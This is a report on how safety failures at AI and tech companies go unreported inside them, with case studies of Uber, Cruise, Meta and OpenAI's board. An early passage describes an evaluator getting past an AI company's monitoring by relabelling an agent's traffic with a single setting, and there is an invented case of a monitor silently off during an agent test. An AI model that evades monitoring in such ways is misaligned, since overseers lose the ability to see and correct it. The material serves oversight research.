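# Early internal reporting of concealed safety failures at AI companies

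## What internal reporting is and how a safety failure stays hidden

Internal reporting means telling someone inside an organisation who has the power to investigate or act that something has gone wrong. The recipient can be a line manager or anyone more senior, up to the board of directors. At an AI company, the problem may be a safety failure, meaning that a system behaves dangerously, or that a safeguard, test or promised procedure does not work or people do not follow it. Employees, contractors and auditors are often the first to notice. They seldom have proof, only an early sign, which is an observation that suggests a safety failure before anyone has proven it or it has done serious harm.

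Suppose an AI company tests a new agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks on its own. A second program, the monitor, is supposed to check the agent's actions during the test and raise an alarm if any are dangerous. According to the test report, the monitor ran throughout and raised no alarm. A week later, an engineer searching the logs for the cause of a billing error finds that the monitor was off for nine hours of the test. The lack of alarms in those hours provides no evidence of how the agent behaved, and managers are about to use the report to decide whether to release the agent.

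Four things have to happen before the discovery does any good. The engineer has to notice the gap and see that it matters, then tell someone with authority, who has to investigate. Finally, the people affected by the failure have to hear the result, including the team that relied on the test, the board, and perhaps a regulator or the public. Information can get lost at each step. A safety failure is concealed, intentionally or not, when people who should know about it do not, whether because someone hid it, did not pass it on, never recorded it or never looked.

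### From noticing to telling

Nobody would have opened the log without the billing error. The London School of Economics' *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) points out that an emerging problem may be invisible because the critical data does not exist or is in the wrong place. It also notes that information technologies have definitions of "error" and "near miss" built into them. Whoever set up the invented company's alarms had planned for a dangerous agent but not for a monitor that stopped working.

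*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example of a similar gap. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, sent one staff member to the AI company Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of its internal monitoring. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic, so that the monitoring no longer covered it at all.

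Such gaps can last. The sociologist Barry Turner called the time before a disaster its "incubation period". According to *Barry Turner*, an article on his work, events that conflict with what people believe about a hazard accumulate unnoticed during this period. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, adds that people filter out warning signals or do not recognise them as warnings, and the problems build up. This idea needs some caution, because anyone who works backwards from a disaster knows which signals mattered, while the engineer does not, and many gaps in logs come to nothing.

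An engineer who does see the problem may still not tell anyone with authority. The engineer may assume somebody else already knows, or think the gap is too small to bother a manager with a week before release. If the engineer only mentions it to a colleague over lunch, a later investigator will find no trace of the conversation, and the company may delete the log itself on its usual schedule. Charnock and colleagues note that the staff who build and run safety systems have knowledge that nobody has formally recorded. They also expect that when outside evaluators question these staff, they may let slip concerns they have not raised with management. This may be the only way such a concern comes out, but Charnock and colleagues count it among the drawbacks of opening staff to questions, because the company loses some control over what outsiders learn.

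A manager who is told about the gap may not investigate it. The manager may think it is trivial, plan to look into it after the release, or be the person who signed the test report. If the manager does not act, the engineer can escalate the report, which means taking it to a more senior or more independent recipient.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats suspected misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. For suspected misconduct, an investigator gathers documents, interviews those involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or a policy. The company promises the reporter an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. For an AI safety concern, the compliance team and subject experts conduct a review that OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. They assess whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with sufficient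 information. They may escalate the matter as far as a board committee, or conclude that it is a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have already made.

That design seems sensible for a disagreement about how much risk to accept. It fits the case of the dead monitor less well, because whether the monitor was on is a question of fact that someone has to check. A reviewer who took "sufficient information" seriously would check, but the policy does not guarantee this.

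Even if the manager confirms the gap and has the monitor repaired, leaders who know about it may not tell the board, the regulator or the public. The repair also doesn't correct decisions that people have already based on the faulty test. Charnock and colleagues expect pressure to leave a near miss out of a published summary on the grounds that it caused no harm, even where it revealed an important weakness. They also point out that an agreement to bring evaluators back after a serious incident only works if the company tells them about the incident, since many such events are visible only from inside the company.

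### Hiding, wilful blindness and honest failure

The same nine hours could have very different explanations. The author of the test report may have known that the monitor was off and written that it was on, which is deliberate hiding. Or the author may have heard that the monitor kept crashing, suspected that it had crashed again, and deliberately avoided opening the log before signing. This is wilful blindness, which means suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. In a third case, an operations team restarted a server and recorded the restart in its own system, the test team used a report template that fills in "monitor: on" by default, and the only fault was that nobody connected the two facts.

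The law defines the middle category, wilful blindness, narrowly. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that defendants are wilfully blind only if they personally believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness meets this standard.

*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a data scientist on a drug trial sees an anomaly that suggests a serious side effect. A simple statistical test on the full data would settle the question, but her manager, who fears for the drug's approval, tells her to stick to the approved analysis plan. Perrier treats this as wilful blindness and distinguishes it from three related states of mind. A company has actual knowledge when it has run a reliable check and has the result. It has constructive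 knowledge, meaning the law treats it as knowing, when it had a reasonable opportunity and the technical capacity to find out but did not. It is negligent when it fails to maintain reasonable systems for staying informed.

Perrier also proposes a way to measure how available a fact was. Each check that a company could run gets a score:

score = 1 / (1 + x/τ) × (1 − ε)

Here x is the expected time the check takes, τ is a reference time that suits the context, and ε is the chance that the check gives a wrong answer. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available check. With an invented reference time of one eight-hour working day and an invented error rate of 1 per cent, a five-minute search of the monitor's log scores about 0.98. If the only way to learn the same fact were to piece together scattered records over forty working days, the score would be about 0.02. The closer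 the score is to 1, the harder it is to excuse the company for not knowing the fact.

The measure is a proposal, not settled law, and Perrier leaves the choice of thresholds to later research. It is useful because it reflects how ignorance looks worse when the answer would have taken five minutes to find. But a high score shows only that knowing would have been easy, and establishing wilful blindness also requires evidence that somebody chose not to know.

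A reporter rarely has that evidence. Perrier's drug-trial manager is an easy case because the reader learns what the manager feared. The data scientist heard only an instruction to keep to the plan. A manager who honestly took the anomaly for noise could have given that instruction in the same words, since approved analysis plans exist partly to stop people from fishing for results. The engineer with the log is in the same position, because the gap looks the same however it came about. To tell an honest mistake from hiding, someone would have to establish from messages and interviews what other people knew and believed. A mistake can also start as honest and turn into hiding once somebody discovers it and decides to keep quiet.

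This is a problem for any company that sorts reports by intent. OpenAI investigates an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but reviews a gap in testing procedures as an AI safety concern. The engineer cannot know which of the two they are reporting. It helps that OpenAI tells staff to report possible misconduct even when they are unsure that it qualifies. It would help more if the company decided how thoroughly to look into a report based on the facts in it, not the reporter's guess about motive.

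### Who can receive a report

External reporting means telling a regulator, legislator, journalist or other outsider. Recipients inside and outside the company differ a good deal in what they can do about a monitor that has stopped working.

| Recipient | What they can do | Where they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Check the facts the same day; repeat the test | May own the deadline, or the mistake |
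| Safety team | Judge how much the failure matters; find out what else it undermines | Often cannot overrule the team that wants to release |
| Legal or compliance office | Preserve records, open an investigation, advise on duties to disclose | Acts for the company, not for the reporter |
| Hotline | Take a report without a name and route it | Decides nothing itself; cannot do much with a vague report |
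| Board | Overrule management; commission an independent inquiry | Gets most of its information from management |
| Outside evaluator | Test the claim independently; sometimes publish | Depends on the company for access |
| Regulator | Demand documents or order changes, where the law gives it the power | May lack that power, or the technical staff |
| Press | Tell the public and everyone whom the company has not told | Cannot compel anyone to answer, and sources may have little legal protection |

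Companies differ in which of these they offer. OpenAI prefers staff to raise AI safety concerns in ordinary working discussions. Those who cannot, or who want an issue to get more attention, can use its compliance team or an anonymous line. OpenAI also states that staff may go to an outside authority without telling the company first. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describe an emergency alerting system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of more capable models. AIWI, a campaign group for AI whistleblowers, stresses that the policy behind the anonymous channel is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, and that other breaches of law fall under other rules.

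A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. By that definition, the engineer becomes a whistleblower when they tell the manager, though many people use the word only for people who report outside the company, and people often dispute whether it fits a given person. Retaliation is harm done to someone because they reported, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of pay. A protected disclosure is a report that meets a law's conditions on who reports, what they report and to whom, which makes retaliation for it unlawful. An accurate and important report can still fail to meet those conditions.

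### Employees, contractors and auditors

Employees usually see the most and have the most to lose. Most sign a confidentiality agreement, a promise not to disclose the company's non-public information, which often includes evidence of a safety failure unless the contract or the law makes an exception. Some contracts add a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticising the company even with facts that are already public. Many employees also hold unvested equity, which is shares or options that the company has promised but that they earn only by staying for a set time, so leaving early can be very expensive. Under at-will employment, the usual arrangement in the United States, an employer can dismiss someone at any time without giving a reason, though not for a reason the law forbids.

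Contractors work under a service agreement or for a supplier, and tend to see less of a company's work than employees do. For example, they may see one batch of test results but not the report that later cites it. A company that dislikes what a contractor reports can decline to renew the contract without dismissing anyone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most existing whistleblower protections cover an organisation's employees, and that extending them to contractors and third parties might require developers to add reporting channels and legal frameworks.

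OpenAI includes contractors in its policy, but asks members of its "extended workforce" to report suspected misconduct to their own employer first, unless OpenAI employees are involved or there is an emergency. Their employer is then responsible for informing OpenAI "as appropriate". This adds another person who could fail to pass the information on, and that person's firm depends on OpenAI for business.

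An outside evaluator is an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. It is also called an auditor when it checks against a standard. According to Charnock and colleagues, most evaluators so far have tested models before release, through an external interface. Such an evaluator would never see the engineer's log. Charnock and colleagues argue for "embedded" assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its own risk-assessment staff. These evaluators would still work under an agreement that may bind them to confidentiality, limit what they copy or take out of the building, and let the company redact parts of their report.

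Evaluators should have no unvested shares to forfeit, but they can depend on the developer in other ways. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings if they rely on the developer for future work or grow close to its staff. They argue that individual evaluators need protection from retaliation by both the developer and their own organisation.

It is often unclear whether outside parties may use an AI company's internal reporting channels. Anthropic wrote its policy on reporting breaches of its scaling rules for employees and board members, but AIWI thinks the policy also appears to be open to research partners and evaluation organisations. AIWI's reading probably predates an update to the policy, which Anthropic posted on March 24, 2026, according to the change log for its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

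## Uber, Cruise and Meta: a warning unanswered, a fact not passed on, data not collected

After most safety failures, nobody outside the company can reconstruct who knew what and when. But in three cases, a death, a dispute with regulators and a group of employees made internal messages public. Two of the cases concern self-driving cars, which an AI system controls on public roads. The third concerns virtual reality headsets made by Meta, which also develops AI models. The evidence varies in strength. Federal investigators examined the Uber crash. Lawyers hired by Cruise and its parent company wrote the fullest account of the Cruise case. The allegations against Meta come from its own current and former staff, and Meta disputes them.

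### Uber: seven recipients and five days

In early 2018 Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona. An employee, the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to take over when the software made a mistake. On March 13 Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit's testing operations, sent an email about the programme's safety record. According to Gizmodo Australia, the recipients were Eric Meyhofer, the head of autonomous vehicles, Jon Thomason, the vice president of software, and five other executives and lawyers. The news site The Information published the email nine months later. It had checked the claims in the 890-word email with current and former Uber employees, according to Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*. Press accounts differ on Miller's job. Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly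 Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, calls him the head of Uber's self-driving truck operations.

Miller reported that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). Smart Cities Dive adds that, by his figures, the cars were hitting something every 15,000 miles and operators had to take control every one to three miles. He also listed incidents that he said nobody had investigated promptly, including a collision and a car that drove along the sidewalk. He thought some operators were poorly trained and behaved badly at the wheel. He asked Uber to put a co-driver back in each vehicle, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

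Miller's email is hard to fault as an internal report. He gave rates that could be checked against the logs, described specific incidents, and asked Uber to return to an arrangement it had used until the previous autumn. He also sent the email to people who could stop the testing. It may have been easier to set aside because Miller was about to leave for another job, so a reader could see it as a departing employee's complaint, and because each of the seven recipients could assume that another would deal with it.

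Much less is publicly known about what those seven people did over the next five days than about what Miller wrote. Uber had not brought back the co-driver by the evening of March 18, when one of its test cars with a single operator hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning legal blame, adopted its findings in November 2019. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. It never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation exceeded what Uber allowed the software's braking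 to handle, and the design relied on the operator to handle such emergencies. The operator was looking down towards her phone, on which her account was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, as contributing factors. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing where she did while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's Department of Transportation.

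The NTSB based its criticism of the unit's safety culture on specific failings. The unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. Those duties fell to the head of operations, who was also responsible for getting the tests done. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers checked the footage infrequently, usually only after someone reported a possible infraction. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever looked at footage of the operator involved in the Tempe crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

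Between April 2017 and February 2018 those checks had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using a phone. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. The company therefore knew that operators used their phones at the wheel, but not how many did, because it recorded a check only when the check found a violation. The 18 could have come from fifty checks or five thousand. Uber could easily have fixed this by recording every check.

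Uber had only recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until the autumn of 2017, a second person sat in the passenger seat and tagged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the tagging, and merged the two jobs. It told the NTSB that this was an operational decision, which allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles.

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. On December 20, 2018, ten days after The Information published Miller's email, it resumed them on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. Each car again carried two people, and the one in the passenger seat now also had an explicit duty to watch the road. When the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber had also set up a separate safety department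 and a procedure for any employee to report a concern and ask for testing to stop.

### Cruise: more than 100 people knew before the first briefing

At Uber, a manager warned the people with authority, but they did not act in time. The leaders of Cruise, a self-driving taxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), learned the crucial fact within hours but did not pass it on.

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Cruise and GM later hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to find out what Cruise had told regulators. The firm gathered more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with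 California's Public Utilities Commission.

A contractor may have been the first to understand that the taxi had dragged the woman. At the scene he photographed a trail of blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the taxi had finally stopped. Someone told him to bring his company phone to a Cruise building and not to upload the pictures to the usual Slack channel. He believed this was meant to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database during the day, but it does not record who views which file, so Quinn Emanuel could not determine whether any of them had looked at the pictures.

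At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out from the car's technical data that it had moved with the woman underneath. He posted this in the incident's Slack channel, where 77 employees were present. More than 100 people joined a crisis meeting at 6:00 a.m. During the call an engineer messaged Wood to ask whether anyone had mentioned the movement. "Not yet. I will raise," Wood answered, and the group discussed it. Senior leaders discussed the dragging at their own meeting at 6:45 a.m. The two meetings had 109 individual participants in total, plus the people in five conference rooms. Both meetings took place before Cruise briefed any regulators.

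Internal reporting had worked very well up to this point. An engineer noticed something alarming in the data and told everyone, and a colleague made sure it was raised at the meeting.

Cruise's first regulatory briefing that day was at 10:30 a.m. with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In a preparatory call, according to an employee's notes, deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick described the car's movement as the "Biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked about it. The team planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and then take questions. During the meeting, Wood's home internet connection kept failing. At least two participants recalled that he paused the video after the first impact to answer questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Afterwards the team marked the question about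 the movement "[Not discussed]" in its talking points. Andrew Rubenstein, a company lawyer who had attended, wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again, that Cruise would send NHTSA the complete version, and that he thought the agency would have questions. Cruise sent it at 1:40 p.m.

The briefing for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, began at 11:30 a.m. Most of the Cruise staff who attended remember the full video playing, with glitches. The DMV's officials do not believe they saw the full video, and one Cruise employee agrees with them. A forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Jeff Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, was in the room with the DMV's director. He later said that he had not yet heard about the dragging and that he had watched the officials' reactions more than the screen.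 Two interviewees said they had heard that a Cruise participant was relieved afterwards that the DMV had not noticed.

Quinn Emanuel found that staff took the same approach to all the meetings that day, which they described as letting the video speak for itself. They expected regulators to see the dragging and ask about it. Eric Danko, who ran federal affairs, maintained afterwards that NHTSA could have asked. But officials who missed the dragging because the screen froze could not have known to ask. Senior leaders, meanwhile, assumed the people giving the briefings would bring it up. After the DMV suspended Cruise's permit, the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that he was struggling with the fact that his government affairs team had not volunteered the information. He had known about the dragging since the morning after the accident and could have asked that afternoon whether anyone had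 told the regulators.

At the last meeting of the day, at 3:30 p.m., Cruise showed the recording to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, and this time it played without trouble. An official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. They replayed the video as many as half a dozen times, and Cruise confirmed that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Two of the four Cruise employees there were seeing the full video for the first time, and one compared it to a "jolt of lightning". The video might therefore have been enough to reveal the movement at the earlier meetings if the connection had been good. By late afternoon Cruise also had reason to worry, because these officials had asked repeatedly about the movement and neither the DMV nor NHTSA had raised it, but nobody called the teams together to compare what had happened in each meeting.

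#### From oversight to false record

Bad internet cannot explain why Cruise's written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. NHTSA requires a description of events before, during and after a crash, within one day and again after ten and thirty days. Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal who had not heard about the dragging. At 11:30 a.m. on October 3 he sent his draft to three people for approval. They included Rubenstein and Fenrick, and Fenrick had discussed the movement that morning. Someone changed "launching" to "deflecting" in the account of how the Nissan threw the woman in front of the taxi, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Some employees told Quinn Emanuel that they thought the form covered only the collision, but the lawyers judged that the plain wording of the requirement did not support this.

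A week later the paralegal asked in a Slack message for updates on the incident, particularly on the pedestrian. A colleague who dealt with the police replied, "Unfortunately no." He meant that he had no news of her medical condition, but the paralegal thought the reply covered the whole incident and filed a ten-day report stating that there were no updates. Cruise let the paralegal decide this without review by a lawyer. Only the thirty-day report, on November 3, mentioned that the car had pulled the woman forward, after GM had pressed Bleich to look into it. Even then, Rubenstein had argued that it was unnecessary because a recall report would soon cover it.

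Cruise's account to journalists began as an honest mistake and became concealment. Shortly after midnight, communications staff drafted a statement that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, which they believed was true. By 7 a.m. senior members of the team knew it was wrong, yet Cruise kept giving it to reporters well into the afternoon, along with a video that ended at the moment of impact. The leadership had decided against issuing a correction, partly to avoid another round of news. The head of communications argued that the company had no obligation to share anything with the press. Cruise did not drop the sentence until October 13, when a lawyer objected to it.

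Cruise's silence also kept the DMV from reviewing the company's decision to keep its cars on the road. Early in the afternoon of October 3, safety and engineering staff asked whether Cruise should ground its fleet until it could improve how the cars detected people underneath them. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify this, which may have been a defensible judgement. Cruise's driverless cars kept running in San Francisco until October 24, when the DMV, which had learned of the car's second movement from another agency, suspended Cruise's permits. In early November Cruise recalled 950 of its driving systems to correct how they responded to such a collision.

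#### Penalties, and the dispute over intent

Cruise's federal penalties totalled $2 million. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty in a consent order, in which Cruise also confirmed that it had found and amended four incomplete crash reports. According to NHTSA, two of the reports at issue had left out what happened after the October 2 collision. In November 2024 Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it while the company keeps to agreed terms. The agreement runs for three years, according to Claims Journal (2024). These sums were small for a GM subsidiary, and losing the right to operate did Cruise far more harm. The company cut its workforce by 24 per cent in December 2023, and 11 employees connected with the briefings left.

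Quinn Emanuel and the prosecutors described Cruise's intent differently. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that anyone at Cruise set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistaken judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. It also pointed out that Cruise would hardly have sent the full video to NHTSA within hours if it had meant to hide the same facts from the DMV. Ten months later, Cruise agreed to resolve a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

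The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The law firm's argument is strongest on the meetings, where Cruise staff at least tried to play the video, while the criminal charge concerned a written report. A company may also accept a charge to end a case, so the agreement is weak evidence of what any particular employee was thinking. But the firm's report is limited too, because the firm did not interview the regulators and was working for the company it was judging. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noticed that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those inside GM, which was also the firm's client. The omission matters because GM's intervention led to the dragging being included in the thirty-day report.

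Commissioning the review helped Cruise. Officials cited the company's timely internal investigation and its offer to cooperate, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. A company that investigates its own failure and publishes the result can expect some credit, although Cruise hired the firm only the day after it lost its permits.

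### Meta: research that lawyers allegedly limited or deleted

Someone at both Uber and Cruise had written down the crucial facts, but in Meta's case, lawyers allegedly kept such facts from being recorded.

On September 9, 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Both had studied how people used the company's virtual reality headsets, and Savage had specialised in young users. A group of current and former employees had already given Congress internal messages, presentations and memos, which the Washington Post described the day before the hearing.

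In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, as Meta was then called, disclosed internal research on harm to teenagers, and Congress held hearings about it. The employees allege that Meta's lawyers then began to screen, edit and sometimes veto research on sensitive subjects, including children in virtual reality. Guidance from the period suggested that researchers could reduce the risk of sensitive research by involving a lawyer, so that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice from disclosure, might cover their communications. It also suggested that they could describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". The employees also allege that lawyers discouraged them from collecting data on how many children under 13 were using the headsets. Savage told the senators that the company knew its virtual reality platform was full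 of underage children and deliberately ignored it.

The most specific allegation concerns a research visit to a family in Germany. A mother told the Meta team that she did not let her sons interact with strangers in virtual reality. Her teenage son interrupted to say that he often met strangers there, and that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten. According to Sattizahn and a second researcher, a superior ordered the team to delete the recording and written notes of the teenager's statement. The internal report described a general fear of grooming among German parents and teenagers but omitted the teenager's account.

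Meta denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said that the employees had stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative. The spokesperson also said that since the start of 2022 the company had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues connected with Reality Labs, its virtual reality division, including work on the safety and well-being of young people. Meta said of the deletions that privacy rules require a company to erase information collected from children under 13 without verifiable consent from a parent or guardian.

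The 180 studies are fair evidence against the claim that Meta stopped looking at safety altogether, but they do not answer the narrower complaint. The figure covers social issues in general, and it leaves out the studies that lawyers turned down, the questions they struck from approved studies, and the findings that someone later softened. A useful reply would give the number of proposals on child safety, how many of them lawyers altered or refused, and why. Privacy could explain why someone erased a recording, but it is harder to see why it would stop researchers from noting, without names, that a family had described adults propositioning a young child.

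However, the employees chose which documents to hand over, and a few bad episodes in a large research programme do not show how common such episodes were. Lawyers also have legitimate reasons to limit the data a company collects about children. Any evidence of wilful blindness at Meta would mostly be in conversations between lawyers and managers, which legal privilege may protect from disclosure.

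### Where the knowledge was lost

Uber, Cruise and Meta each lost knowledge of a failure at a different step between noticing it and informing the people affected. If the allegations are true, Meta lost it at the first step, because the company did not count the children on its platform and its staff therefore had no data in which to notice a failure. In the case of the German family, the loss came one step later, when a superior allegedly removed what researchers had already heard. The testimony and documents do not prove how many children were harmed, and finding out would have required the missing data.

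More than 100 people at Cruise knew the main fact, but nobody was in charge of telling the regulators, and the DMV left its briefing without learning it. The record does not prove that any one person decided to deceive the DMV, and the omission did not require such a decision.

Uber received Miller's warning but had not investigated it when one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg five days later. It is hard to judge whether heeding the warning would have saved her. Uber had time to stop the tests, since it halted them everywhere within a day of her death, and a full pause would have kept the car off that road. But Miller's reported remedy was to put a second person in each car, and the effect of that is less certain. Under the old arrangement, the second person worked on a laptop and might also have missed her. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to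 avoid the crash or make it less severe, and during a night-time re-enactment a police officer could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The operator had been streaming a television show for most of an hour, which would have been harder to do next to a colleague. A second person would therefore probably have improved Herzberg's chances, though nobody can say by how much.

Other measures would have taken longer than five days. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car could not prioritize competing brake commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.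 Among the changes made after her death, Uber and Volvo enabled the two systems to run together.

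## What OpenAI's directors were told before November 2023

Robbie Miller sent his warning at Uber to executives and lawyers, while insiders at OpenAI took their concerns about the chief executive, Sam Altman, to directors who had the power to dismiss him. The directors dismissed him on November 17, 2023, and agreed four days later to take him back.

The directors sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business. The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was a separate group inside the company that reviewed risky models and features before release.

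Much of the evidence about what the directors heard comes from *Musk v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in which co-founder Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. Witnesses testified under oath, but Musk's lawyers were trying to portray Altman as a liar, as DW reported, and they chose their questions accordingly. In May 2026 the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his directors.

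### What the directors learned late

Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, gave several examples on a podcast in May 2024. She said that nobody told the board about ChatGPT before its release in November 2022 and that the directors learned of it on Twitter, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, supported this at the Musk v. Altman trial. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports her testimony that the entire board had expressed extreme concern about the lack of communication. Musk's side called Zilis as a witness, and her answers often differed slightly from those in her sworn pretrial deposition. But she had also texted Altman her support after his removal, so she was not hostile to him.

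Toner also said that Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in the company. This has little to do with safety, but it gave her a reason to doubt his other statements. Her more serious claim was that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it basically impossible for them to know how well those processes worked.

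*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises the most specific example, which comes from the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. In the winter of 2022 Altman reportedly told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft, apparently the DSB, had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey relied on insiders. When a lawyer put two sentences from one of her articles to Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2022, he confirmed one and corrected the other. Her reporting therefore deserves some weight, but the committee's records would be much better evidence.

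The claim about India has firmer support. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that GPT-4 was released in a test there through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, before the DSB reviewed it. She thought that the risk was small but that skipping the review set a bad precedent. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the red flags that led to Altman's removal. Campbell's testimony supports the claim that the company missed a required step, but it doesn't show whether Altman knew at the time or chose to keep it from the directors.

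The same article reports that Altman lied to one director about whether another, Tasha McCauley, intended to remove Toner from the board. McCauley could say herself what she had intended, but the directors had to rely on what other people told them about safety approvals.

### Sutskever's memo

Toner testified that Altman's removal began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about him. She already had doubts, but she said that what Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told the directors had significantly strengthened those doubts.

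In a deposition on October 1, 2025, Sutskever described what he had told the directors. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces much of his testimony. He had talked to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He answered with a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. Sutskever thought the directors should dismiss Altman. He also sent them a similar memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

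Sutskever sent the memos using a form of disappearing email because he worried that they would leak. He did not send them to Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear." Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He was waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly with Altman, and he got one after several directors left in quick succession.

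Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever fully believed what she told him and did not check it with the other people involved. One passage concerned Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the startup investment firm he had once run. Sutskever heard the story from Murati, who had heard it from a colleague, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. Another section alleged subtle retaliation against Murati for feedback she had given Altman. Diane Yoon had attended meetings between the two, but Sutskever did not speak to her either. He said it had not occurred to him. The memo suggested people the directors might want to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had followed up.

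One section of the memo dealt directly with a safety procedure, alleging that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought about the DSB and GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. In his deposition, Sutskever could not say whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought he knew at the time, but his knowledge was second-hand.

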